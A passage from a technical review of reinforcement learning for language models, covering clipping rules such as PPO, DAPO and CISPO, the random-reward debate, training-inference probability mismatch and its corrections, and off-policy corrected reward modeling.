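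The developers' alternative, *CISPO*, caps the weight and treats it as a constant, so each token's update is

min(ρ, 1 + ε_high)·A·∇log π,

where ∇log π is the direction that raises the token's log-probability and ε_high sets the cap. Every token still contributes. This is ordinary truncation applied to the gradient, and *MiniMax-M1* acknowledges that it makes the gradient slightly biased.

The next table compares the rules by the factor that multiplies A·∇log π in a token's update. For illustration, it uses ε = 0.2, an upper range of 0.28 for DAPO, c = 3 for dual clipping and a cap of 2 for CISPO.

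| Rule | A > 0, ρ = 0.5 | A > 0, ρ = 1.25 | A > 0, ρ = 5 | A < 0, ρ = 0.5 | A < 0, ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction without clipping | 0.5 | 1.25 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| PPO | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| PPO with dual clipping | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DAPO | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| CISPO | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Clipping without correction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

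CISPO limits the size of each update but never stops a token's probability from rising. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, it matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half as many training steps. Its developers still use it in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent algorithms.

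Other rules treat good and bad responses differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one called TOPR, which works on whole responses. It applies no correction to responses with positive rewards and caps the ratio at 1 for those with negative rewards. A bad response therefore counts for less as the model becomes less likely to write it.

### The correction that PPO leaves out

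PPO's ratio corrects for the choice of one token but not for the text before it. The older model wrote that text, and the current model might have been more or less likely to write it. An unbiased estimate would also multiply by the ratios of all the earlier tokens, but the variance of such products grows exponentially with length.

Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, calculated the effect of each choice exactly, using sequences of six tokens from a vocabulary of four. The reward depended only on the last token, and the current policy had moved far from the old one. Siboni raised the product of the earlier ratios to a power α, so α = 0 gives PPO without clipping and α = 1 gives the full correction. The table shows the cosine of the angle between the average gradient and the true one, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

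| α | Mean squared error of the estimated improvement | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (PPO) | 0.296 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.229 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.81 |
| 1 (full correction) | 2.90 | 1 |

PPO's estimate of the improvement had almost no bias in this test, at most 0.0003, but its average gradient was 78 degrees away from the true direction, an error that more data would not fix. The full correction removes this error but has about ten times PPO's mean squared error. A partial correction with α = 0.25 had a smaller error in direction and a lower mean squared error than PPO.

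Better gradients only sometimes led to better training. Siboni argues that the correction helps when later tokens still affect the reward and when the best later token depends on the earlier ones. On a task of this kind with a small pretrained language model, α = 0.1 raised the average reward early in training by 6.7 percentage points over PPO and improved it in all 16 pairs of runs. The full correction gained almost nothing. When the reward depended only on the last token, it did worse than PPO in all ten pairs.

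In factory-scheduling tasks with standard settings, the policy moved so little between batches that there was almost nothing to correct, and the correction came out ahead in only 4 of 60 comparisons. It helped on hard scheduling tasks when Siboni reused each early batch 30 times and later switched the correction off. Keeping it on throughout training made no difference or made results worse.

### Clipping and entropy

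The lower and upper limits of PPO's clipping range have opposite effects on entropy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) isolate these effects in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* by considering random rewards unrelated to the response. With such rewards and no clipping, upward and downward updates cancel on average, and entropy stays the same to a first approximation.

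The upper limit removes some upward updates. Most of these are for unlikely tokens, since likely ones rarely reach the limit. The remaining updates push unlikely tokens down on balance, so entropy falls. The lower limit removes downward updates for tokens that have already lost probability. These are also mostly unlikely tokens, so the lower limit protects them and entropy rises.

The proof uses a simplified model and assumes that one token has most of the probability at each position. Language models often meet this condition. In a model that Park and colleagues trained on school mathematics, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. When they reset a model's weights to make its predictions nearly uniform, clipping had no clear effect on entropy.

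They also checked the effect in a real network with a standard optimiser. They copied the model after one update and changed only the clipping rule for the next. The upper limit lowered the entropy by about 0.0015, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. This fits their finding that a symmetric range of 0.2 reduces entropy overall.

With real rewards, entropy usually falls with or without clipping, because training suppresses wrong answers, but clipping still affects how far it falls. Park and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each limit removed in turn and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Without the upper limit, at least one of 32 attempts was correct on 58.5% of problems, compared with 53.5% for the symmetric range and 50.2% without the lower limit. A single attempt was correct about 38% of the time on average, with or without the upper limit. Removing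 the upper limit therefore seems to have made the answers more varied without making a typical answer better. They ran each setting only three times, and the averages varied by three to five points between runs.

### The dispute over random rewards

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen-Math models improved at mathematics when a coin flip decided the reward for each answer. Several other model families showed no similar gain. The researchers attributed the improvement to clipping. Random rewards give no information about which answers are right, but clipping's upper limit lets likely tokens gain more probability than unlikely ones. Training could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tended to do, which for Qwen-Math was often correct.

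Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with and without clipping and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH500. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changed.

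That calculation is weaker evidence than the unclipped runs because it compares average sizes. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is noise that averages to about zero, while the effect of clipping can be in the same direction every time, so even a small bias could matter over many updates. The unclipped runs show that a model can improve on random rewards without any clipping bias.

Lower entropy doesn't explain the gains either. Clipping reduced entropy in these experiments, but the unclipped runs often improved while their entropy rose. Park and colleagues also found that random rewards with clipping reduced entropy in the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, although Shao and colleagues had seen clear gains mainly in Qwen.

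Chen and colleagues suggest that accurate models benefit more from random rewards because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Their formula explains why training is steadier for such models, but not why accuracy would rise on average, because the total advantage of the correct answers averages zero under random rewards, however accurate the model is.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested this explanation with two versions of the OLMo-2 model, the second of which had 5 billion more tokens of training. In each comparison, both versions learned from the same stored responses, with the same random rewards and the same training rule. When the responses came from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When they came from the later version, the gains were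 2.9 and 13.7. Neither clipping nor the accuracy of the responses can therefore be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues propose that the later version already had abilities it wasn't using, which even random updates could bring out.

The results also varied widely. The later version started at 13.5% accuracy and reached 80% in its best run on the earlier version's responses, but its average gain was only 4.5 points. A few successful runs can mislead readers about what random rewards usually do. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent improvement and attributed the reported gains partly to flaws in the evaluation.

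### Variance control or a limit on change

PPO uses its ratio to multiply each update, which corrects for outdated data, and to determine which tokens to clip. Clipping could stabilise training by removing large weights, which reduces variance, or by limiting how far the policy moves. Two sets of experiments separate these possibilities by removing one part at a time.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, trained small language models on data from older versions of the same model. With a clipping range of 0.2, the results were nearly identical with and without the importance correction. When they removed both clipping and the correction, training collapsed. Without the correction, a much wider clipping range, which allowed ratios from 0.4 to 3, sped up learning, and training remained stable in every setting except the most extreme,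 where all the data came from the initial model.

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison by removing clipping and keeping the correction. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on number puzzles, with two updates per batch. Removing clipping made training unstable, while removing the correction had a negligible effect on stability and slowed learning only slightly.

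These results suggest that clipping mainly works by limiting how much the policy changes. Without the correction, every weight is 1, so clipping has no large weights to remove, yet in both studies training without the correction still failed when clipping was removed too. The correction probably matters little because most ratios stay close to 1 when there are few updates per batch. Chen and colleagues report that clipping usually affects less than 1% of tokens in GRPO training.

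PPO's limit is only partial because it restarts with every batch. With a single update per batch, every ratio is exactly 1 (unless the generating and training software disagree), so clipping has no effect. Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO improved at first in this setting, then collapsed within 800 steps, after the model had moved far from its starting point. Outdated data can't have caused the collapse, since all the data were current. A small penalty for moving away from the starting model only delayed it.

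They prevented collapse by dropping responses whose average token probability under the current model was above about 0.86. Dropping the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so it mattered which responses they removed. Their explanation is that changing the probability of a near-certain token alters the policy more. By their formula, a small change in a token's probability produces at least 25 times as much divergence at 0.99 as at 0.5.

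Some models train without any such limit. A version of GRPO that doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards stayed stable without clipping for 300 steps, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its smaller updates. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping, while a Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps and then failed when its gradients exploded. CISPO also trains large models successfully, although it only caps the weights. This is possibly because it keeps the correction, so a token with a negative advantage counts for less as its probability falls, whereas without the correction training would keep pushing that token down at full strength.

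Both sets of experiments used fairly small models, and Zhang and colleagues tested their method with at most 16 updates per batch. They expect the correction to matter more as the data become more outdated. The ratios are then further from 1, so dropping the correction adds more bias and keeping it adds more variance.

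## When the software that generates text and the software that trains disagree

Most developers load the same weights into two programs. One, such as vLLM, generates text quickly, and another, such as FSDP, computes the gradients. The two programs often give the same token different probabilities, so the data are off-policy even before the first update on each batch, which would otherwise need no importance correction because the current model has just generated the responses. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) described this *training-inference mismatch* in a blog post and found tokens to which one program gave a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0.

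### Where the mismatch comes from

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Many models use BF16, a 16-bit format that can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 and then adding 1 again gives 256, because each result rounds back down. Adding 1 and 1 first and then adding 256 gives 258. Generation and training software order their calculations differently for speed, and a single program may change the order when the batch size changes.

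Most of the resulting differences are tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learling via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compares the two programs' probabilities for one sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote about a competition problem. The probabilities nearly matched at most positions, but at one, the generation software gave the highest probability to the word "that", while the training software gave it to a colon and a new paragraph. In training runs with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap was small, but some tokens' log-probabilities differed by nearly 1, meaning one program gave them about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

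Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* that the largest gaps between the two programs' probabilities grow with response length and with differences in how the programs divide the model among processors. They narrowed the gap, but did not close it, by changing vLLM to return the probabilities it actually samples from and to use 32-bit precision in the last layer.

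The problem is worse in *mixture-of-experts* models, which have many subnetworks ("experts") in each layer and send each token to only a few of them. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one a program uses. *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two programs on a model with 24 such layers. On average, the programs chose different experts in 3.7 layers per token, and they agreed in every layer for only 8% of tokens. The differences between their log-probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a model without experts. The standard deviation was still 0.24 for tokens where the programs agreed in every layer, and it rose to 0.46 where they disagreed in at least seven. Differences in expert choice therefore seem to increase the mismatch without being its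 only cause, although disagreements about earlier tokens may explain part of the 0.24.

Developers also deliberately widen the gap to speed up generation, which took about 70% of the training time in one of Yao and colleagues' setups with a 32-billion-parameter model. Some developers *quantise* the generator, storing its weights with fewer bits. Others keep generating text with old weights while training continues, which makes the samples stale. *Rollout Correction*, part of the documentation for the training library verl, lists stale weights alongside several other sources of off-policy data, such as replaying responses from earlier iterations.

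### Two ratios that are easy to confuse

Let q be the probability that the generation software gave a token when it wrote it. Let p_old be the training software's probability for the same token with the same weights, and p_new its probability with the current weights. The full importance ratio is a product:

p_new/q = (p_old/q) × (p_new/p_old) = k × ρ.

The *mismatch ratio* k compares two programs running the same weights, while the *update ratio* ρ, used in PPO's objective, compares two sets of weights in the same program. Dropping ρ did little harm in the ablations with few updates per batch, but this doesn't imply that dropping k would be harmless, because k can be far from 1 even before the first update.

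PPO implementations obtain the old probability in two ways. With *recomputation*, the training software calculates p_old, so PPO's ratio is ρ and omits k. With *bypass*, PPO uses the generation software's q instead, so its ratio is k × ρ and the clipping range has to cover both. Suppose a token has a positive advantage and a mismatch ratio of 1.5. Under bypass, PPO clips it on the first update, even though the policy hasn't changed. Yao and colleagues therefore apply PPO's objective to ρ alone and multiply it by a capped k.

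### Correcting a whole response or each token

Suppose no update has happened since generation, so p_old and p_new are the same and only k needs correcting. For a response of T tokens with advantage A, the unbiased policy gradient is

E_q[ (k₁ · k₂ · … · k_T) · A · Σ ∇log p_t ],

where p_t is the training software's probability for token t. If the weights have changed, each k becomes k × ρ. Li and Liu (2025) note that this *sequence-level* correction has no bias but a variance that grows exponentially with length, as with any long product of weights. Most developers use a *token-level* approximation instead:

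E_q[ Σ k_t · A · ∇log p_t ].

Like PPO's ratio, k_t corrects only the choice of token t. It ignores the mismatch in the earlier text and in the later text, even though the later text also affected the reward. Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025) describe the token-level objective as a first-order approximation, which is accurate only when both the mismatch and the staleness are small.

*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of the uncorrected gradient. Let Δ be the largest total variation distance between the two programs' next-token distributions (the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any set of tokens), and let B be the largest gradient of a single token's log-probability. If rewards are 0 or 1, the error is at most 2BΔT². One factor of T arises because the distance between the two distributions over whole responses can grow by Δ with each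 of the T tokens, and the other because the gradient sums T terms.

The token-level correction fixes only one of the T steps for each term, so the same argument gives 2BΔT(T − 1), which is hardly lower. This is a worst case, and real errors partly cancel. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives tighter bounds that grow as T^1.5 or T. These bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token in the response, which PPO clipping cannot control because it treats each token separately. The paper's method therefore drops whole responses when the two policies are too far apart.

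### One response under each correction

The table shows the main corrections applied to a four-token response, with a cap of 2. The rows below the probabilities give the weight on each token's gradient.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation software's probability | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Training software's probability | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
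| Exact token ratio | 1.1 | 0.9 | 4 | 1 |
| Truncated token ratio | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Masked token ratio | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact sequence ratio | 3.96 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Truncated sequence ratio | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Masked sequence ratio | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length-normalised sequence ratio | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling for this problem, applying the cap to k, so token 3 keeps half of its exact weight. *Masked importance sampling*, from Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), gives zero weight to any ratio above the cap. Masking discards more of the signal, but it may be the better choice if extreme ratios mostly come from numerical faults. When masking is applied to whole sequences, a single odd token can remove the entire response, as token 3 does here.

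The last row uses the ratio from GSPO, an algorithm that Chujie Zheng and colleagues published in 2025. GSPO takes the T-th root of the product, which is the geometric mean of the token ratios, then clips the result much as PPO does. The root keeps the ratio of a long response close to 1. A 1,000-token response with the same product of 3.96 would have a length-normalised ratio of only 1.0014. Taking the root greatly reduces the variance, but the root of an importance weight no longer corrects for the difference between the two distributions, so the estimate is biased even without clipping.

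GSPO's ratio also compares new and old policies. With recomputation, it would be exactly 1 in this example, and the mismatch would go uncorrected. The 1.41 applies only under bypass. The geometric mean can also be used to filter responses by mismatch. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 uses it to decide which responses to mask.

### Does the mismatch cause collapse?

An early hint came from Liu and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-14B-Base to use tools over several turns, with 1,024 responses per step. All four runs learned for a while and then collapsed as their gradients exploded. Even the runs that used each batch for only one update failed, so reusing old data could not be the whole explanation.

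Yao and colleagues found that truncation improved the training of Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics but made no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a smaller mismatch. When they compared methods on grade-school mathematics with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, only truncation worked consistently. Using the exact token ratio could make training crash, because rare huge values of the ratio amplified the noise in the gradient. When the 32-billion-parameter model was quantised to 8-bit integers for generation, training with truncation did as well as it did with 16-bit generation, and better than training with 16-bit generation and no correction.

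Zhong and colleagues isolated the cause by building a generator, *VeXact*, whose log-probabilities match the training software's bit for bit. They first used plain policy-gradient training with one update per batch, so that the choice of generator was the only difference between the runs. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the run that generated text with vLLM began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The run with VeXact kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

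When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO using VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, it dropped from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and was near zero after step 1,665. Under bypass, it fell to roughly 0.4 and stayed there. The average divergence between the new and old policies, a common warning sign, looked normal in the recomputation run while the reward was falling. Repeating the comparison with two more random seeds, another dataset and a Llama model gave the same ranking.

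Corrections recovered most of the loss in this setting. The best combination truncated the token-level mismatch ratios and dropped responses whose accumulated mismatch was too large. Its reward closely followed that of the VeXact run. Dropping responses based on k worked better than using k × ρ, probably because including ρ also penalises ordinary learning. But Zhong and colleagues could identify the best combination only because they had the exact run for comparison, which most developers lack.

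### When a lower learning rate works better

The corrections worked less well in other experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with one update per batch. Accuracy collapsed at around step 300, just as the gap between the two programs widened. They tried truncation and masking with a cap of 2. Token-level truncation prevented the collapse, but the other corrections only postponed it, and it was then more complete than without them.

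Reducing the learning rate from 1e-6 to 1e-7 kept the mismatch small, but that comparison is hard to interpret because 3,000 steps at the lower rate match only 300 at the higher one. A learning-rate schedule provides better evidence. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the average response suddenly grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 well before the collapse, which by the T² bound makes the worst-case error 9 to 16 times as large. Their schedule keeps the full learning rate until some time after this surge, then halves it at regular intervals down to a tenth of its starting value.

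On the 4-billion-parameter model, the surge came at about step 110. Halving every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, but halving every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the surge came at step 90, and halving every 160 steps worked best. Zhang and colleagues recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurs, a rule fitted to these two models. The schedule also stabilized the run with token-level masking, and it raised accuracy further when combined with truncation.

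A standard inequality explains why smaller steps help. Let g be the true gradient, b the bias of its estimate, V the variance, η the learning rate and L a limit on the curvature of the objective. The expected improvement from one step is then at least

η·g·(g + b) − (L·η²/2)·(|g + b|² + V).

Halving η halves the first term but quarters the second, so noise does less damage per unit of progress. The effect of the bias is in the first term, so it shrinks only as fast as the progress does. If the bias is large enough to make g·(g + b) negative, the inequality doesn't guarantee progress at any learning rate.

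These experiments don't prove that the mismatch started the collapse. A lower learning rate also protects against other kinds of instability, and a widening gap could be a symptom of a model that is already failing. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that training moves the weights into regions where small numerical errors have larger effects.

### Separating confidence from discrepancy

Yu and colleagues object that a fixed cap on k treats tokens unequally. They measure the discrepancy by ε, the difference between the log-odds that the two programs give a token, where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). The mismatch ratio is then exactly

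k = p + (1 − p)·e^ε,

where p is the training software's probability. Suppose e^ε is 3. A token with p = 0.2 has a ratio of 2.6, while a token with p = 0.99 has a ratio of 1.02. A cap of 2 reduces the first and ignores the second, although the discrepancy is the same.

In their measurements, the typical size of ε varied by a factor of only 1.8 between the least and most confident tokens, while that of log k varied by a factor of about 320,000. *Calibrated importance sampling* therefore caps e^ε at 1 + λ for every token, which is the same as replacing k with

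min(k, 1 + λ·(1 − p)).

They set λ to 2.3, so the cap is above 2 for tokens with a probability below about 0.57 and close to 1 for near-certain tokens. In the four-token example, token 3 would get a weight of 2.38 instead of 2. For near-certain tokens, the cap's margin above 1 becomes smaller than the rounding error in the stored probabilities, so the method raises 1 − p to 0.005 whenever it is smaller.

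Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics and tested them on five sets of problems. The table gives average accuracy over three runs. The IcePop method masks tokens whose ratio is above or below a fixed range.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
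| Exact token ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Truncated token ratio | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Truncated sequence ratio | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Masked sequence ratio | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| FP16 precision | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Calibrated | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The calibrated method scored highest on all three models, but it led the next best method by 0.4 to 0.7 points, about as much as scores varied between runs. Its lead also depended on λ. On the first model, the other positive values tested gave scores between 32.5% and 34.1%, slightly below IcePop.

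In the ablations, lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13, which truncates about as many tokens as the calibrated method does, reduced the first model's accuracy to 8.9%. Raising very small weights as well as capping large ones reduced it to 6.0%. In a trained model, ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in k, so raising the small weights added bias and removed almost no noise.

### How the mismatch grows

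*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) tracks the two ratios separately during training. It calls log k the *numerical discrepancy* and log ρ, with ρ measured from the generator's weights, the *policy lag*. The tests trained small Qwen3 models on number puzzles for 40 steps, a short enough period to show the growth before most runs had collapsed.

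The numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 per token with a quantised generator, while the policy lag grew by two orders of magnitude with a generator that kept its initial weights. Policy lag compounds because it biases the next update, and the biased update moves the model further from the generator. A constant discrepancy doesn't compound, though it can still bias every update in the same way.

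Suppose there are two possible next tokens, X and Y. The training software gives each a probability of 0.5, while the generation software gives X 0.6 and Y 0.4. Both tokens lead to an advantage of −1, so neither is better than the other. If tokens were sampled with the training software's probabilities, the updates from X and Y would cancel on average. But the generation software produces X more often, so the average update lowers the training software's probability of X and moves it further from the generation software's. With an advantage of +1, the average update would raise that probability and move it closer. Li and colleagues call this part of the update the *drift*. Exact importance weights, 0.83 for X and 1.25 for Y, remove it. So does *score centring*, a method from Marek and Ryabinin that calculates the average update direction under the generation software's probabilities and subtracts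 it.

The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved after 40 steps, averaged over three runs. A dash means Li and colleagues didn't run that combination.

| Correction | Qwen3-0.6B, quantised generator | Qwen3-0.6B, stale generator | Qwen3-1.7B, stale generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2% | 8.2% | 33.4% |
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | – |
| Truncated token ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% | 0.5% |
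| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
| Truncation and centring | 46.0% | 32.0% | – |
| Discrepancy-lag correction | – | 31.7% | 51.9% |
| Up-to-date 16-bit generator | 46.5% | 46.5% | 57.6% |

Centring was enough for the constant discrepancy but not for the growing lag. Importance weighting handled the lag better until the weights became too uneven. On Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size fell below half the batch at step 11, when the model began to diverge from one trained on fresh data.

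The *discrepancy-lag correction* clips the ratio ρ, uses centring for the ratio k, and copies the current weights to the generator when the effective sample size falls below half. Without the copying, two of three runs on Qwen3-1.7B ended below their starting accuracy, although their divergence from on-policy training looked normal when measured on text from the stale generator. The models had shifted towards tokens that the generator almost never wrote, so reweighting its text could not correct them. Each run with the full method needed only one copy in 40 steps.

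Li and colleagues found a constant discrepancy, which seems to conflict with the growing one that Zhang and colleagues found. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues add up the gap over each response, so their measure rises with length even if the gap per token stays the same. But their responses lengthened at around step 110 and the gap widened at around step 300, so length can't explain everything. Li and colleagues' forty steps may be too few for the numerical discrepancy to start growing.

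### Removing the cause

Developers can also make the two programs agree. The option that takes the least compute is to use FP16, which has the same number of bits as BF16 and represents numbers between 1 and 2 eight times as finely, but covers a narrower range. Penghui Qi and colleagues recommended the change in 2025, but later results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues saw an FP16 run collapse much as the BF16 run had, and in Yu and colleagues' tests FP16 was at most 0.3 points better than no correction.

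For mixture-of-experts models, *routing replay* records which experts the generator used and makes the training software use the same ones. Zheng and colleagues say it plays a crucial role in stabilising these models. It requires storing and transferring the expert choices for every token, and it does not remove the ordinary rounding errors.

Deterministic *kernels* (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic) are the most thorough fix. VeXact uses the same kernels for generation and training and adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This removes the numerical mismatch completely, with no threshold to tune and no discarded responses, but it runs more slowly. It can't help with stale samples, because a generator with old weights gives different probabilities even with identical arithmetic. A developer who generates text asynchronously therefore still needs to correct ρ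 or update the generator more often.

### Exploitation or noise

Zhong and colleagues write that under bypass the optimiser "exploits numerical artifacts" in the training software. Their evidence is that in the first ten steps of a run on grade-school mathematics, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to their advantage, while none did with VeXact. This shows that the mismatch distorts updates, but not that training selects for errors that raise its own score.

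*The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang et al., 2026) provides a way to identify exploitation. The improvement in the policy that generates text equals the improvement in the training software's version of the policy, plus the change in the gap between the two. Exploitation would mean that the training software's version earned more reward while the generated responses earned less. The 17.3% doesn't measure this, because it counts tokens, not reward.

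Other results are evidence against exploitation. When a network memorises positive-unlabelled data, its training score keeps improving while its true performance falls. In the collapses described here, the training reward falls too, because it is measured on responses the generator produced. Li and colleagues also tested responses sampled directly from their trained models, without the quantised or stale generator. The uncorrected models still did badly, so training had produced a poor policy, not a good one that the generator failed to reproduce.

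Random noise is not a full explanation either. Zhong and colleagues found that recomputation shifted the training signal more for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive ones, whereas pure noise would affect both alike. With a quantised generator, removing the drift was enough to restore normal accuracy. The evidence best fits a systematic bias that grows with stale weights, plus noise from uneven ratios. A more direct test for exploitation would be to sample responses from the training software at intervals during a collapse and compare their rewards with those of the generator's responses.

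## Correcting reward models and preference data for bias

The corrections described so far take the rewards as given. But in RLHF, the reward comes from a model fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and annotators sometimes pick the worse response by mistake. In training on mathematics or code, the reward often comes from a program that misjudges some answers. Researchers have proposed corrections for all of these errors. Some are exactly unbiased for a fixed model, but a language model changes as it trains on them.

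### Reweighting the reward model's training data

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley–Terry* assumption that an annotator prefers response a to response b with probability σ(R(a) − R(b)), where R is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training minimises the average of −log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)) over the annotators' comparisons.

The responses in the preference comparisons come from the starting model, so it acts as the logging policy. As training changes the language model's responses, the reward model becomes less accurate on them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that ordinary RLHF can therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and training.

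Suppose annotators like 30-word summaries best, the starting model mostly writes 10 to 25 words, and the reward model is so simple that it can only learn "longer is better" or "shorter is better". More comparisons of these summaries strengthen the evidence that longer is better. The language model then learns to write longer and longer summaries, and the reward model keeps rewarding the extra length past 30 words. A reward model fitted to comparisons of 40-word and 50-word summaries would have learned that shorter is better.

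The argument applies only if no single set of reward model parameters can represent the annotators' preferences on every response. If one could, it would be best for every policy's responses, and training on unlimited data would find it.

Ackermann and colleagues weight each comparison by how much more likely the current policy is to write that pair of responses:

w = [π(winner)·π(loser)] / [π₁(winner)·π₁(loser)],

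where π is the current policy and π₁ the starting model. The probabilities of the prompt and of the annotator's choice cancel. For a fixed reward model, the weighted average loss is an unbiased estimate of its loss on pairs that the current policy would write.

These weights are products over every token of two responses, so they vary enormously. If the current policy makes each token 10% more likely in two 106-token responses, the weight is about 600 million. The paper's error bound is proportional to the largest weight. With the 278,496 comparisons in the paper's experiments, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss once that weight passes about 200.

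### How much the weights contribute

Two changes make the weights usable. The first replaces the starting model's probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% of that probability and 10% of the current policy's, which caps the weight at 10. The second raises the result to the power 0.001. The maximum weight is then 10^0.001, or about 1.0023, and a pair that the current policy is a trillion times less likely to write than the starting model still has a weight of 0.97. The weights in Ackermann and colleagues' language-model experiments were therefore almost equal, and little of the formal correction remained. They describe the exponent as roughly equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, but for two 106-token responses that would require an exponent of about 0.005.

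The method trains in rounds of 100,000 responses. After each round, it retrains the reward model with new weights and resets parts of the optimiser. It also changes the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point, so that the penalty measures distance from the latest version of the model instead. To avoid paying annotators, Ackermann and colleagues used a larger reward model to label the comparisons and evaluate the results. The table shows how often this larger model scored the trained model's response higher than a reference response.

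| Model and task | Ordinary RLHF | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains on summaries are large, but an ablation suggests that most of them don't come from the weights. In a single run with Pythia 1B, ordinary RLHF won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the penalty's reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and two rounds of the full method reached 68.6%. The 1.1-point difference is well within the standard deviation between runs, which was about three points. Three rounds reached 71.7%, so retraining may help more over more rounds. Changing the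 exponent had no consistent effect, with win rates of 74.4% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03.

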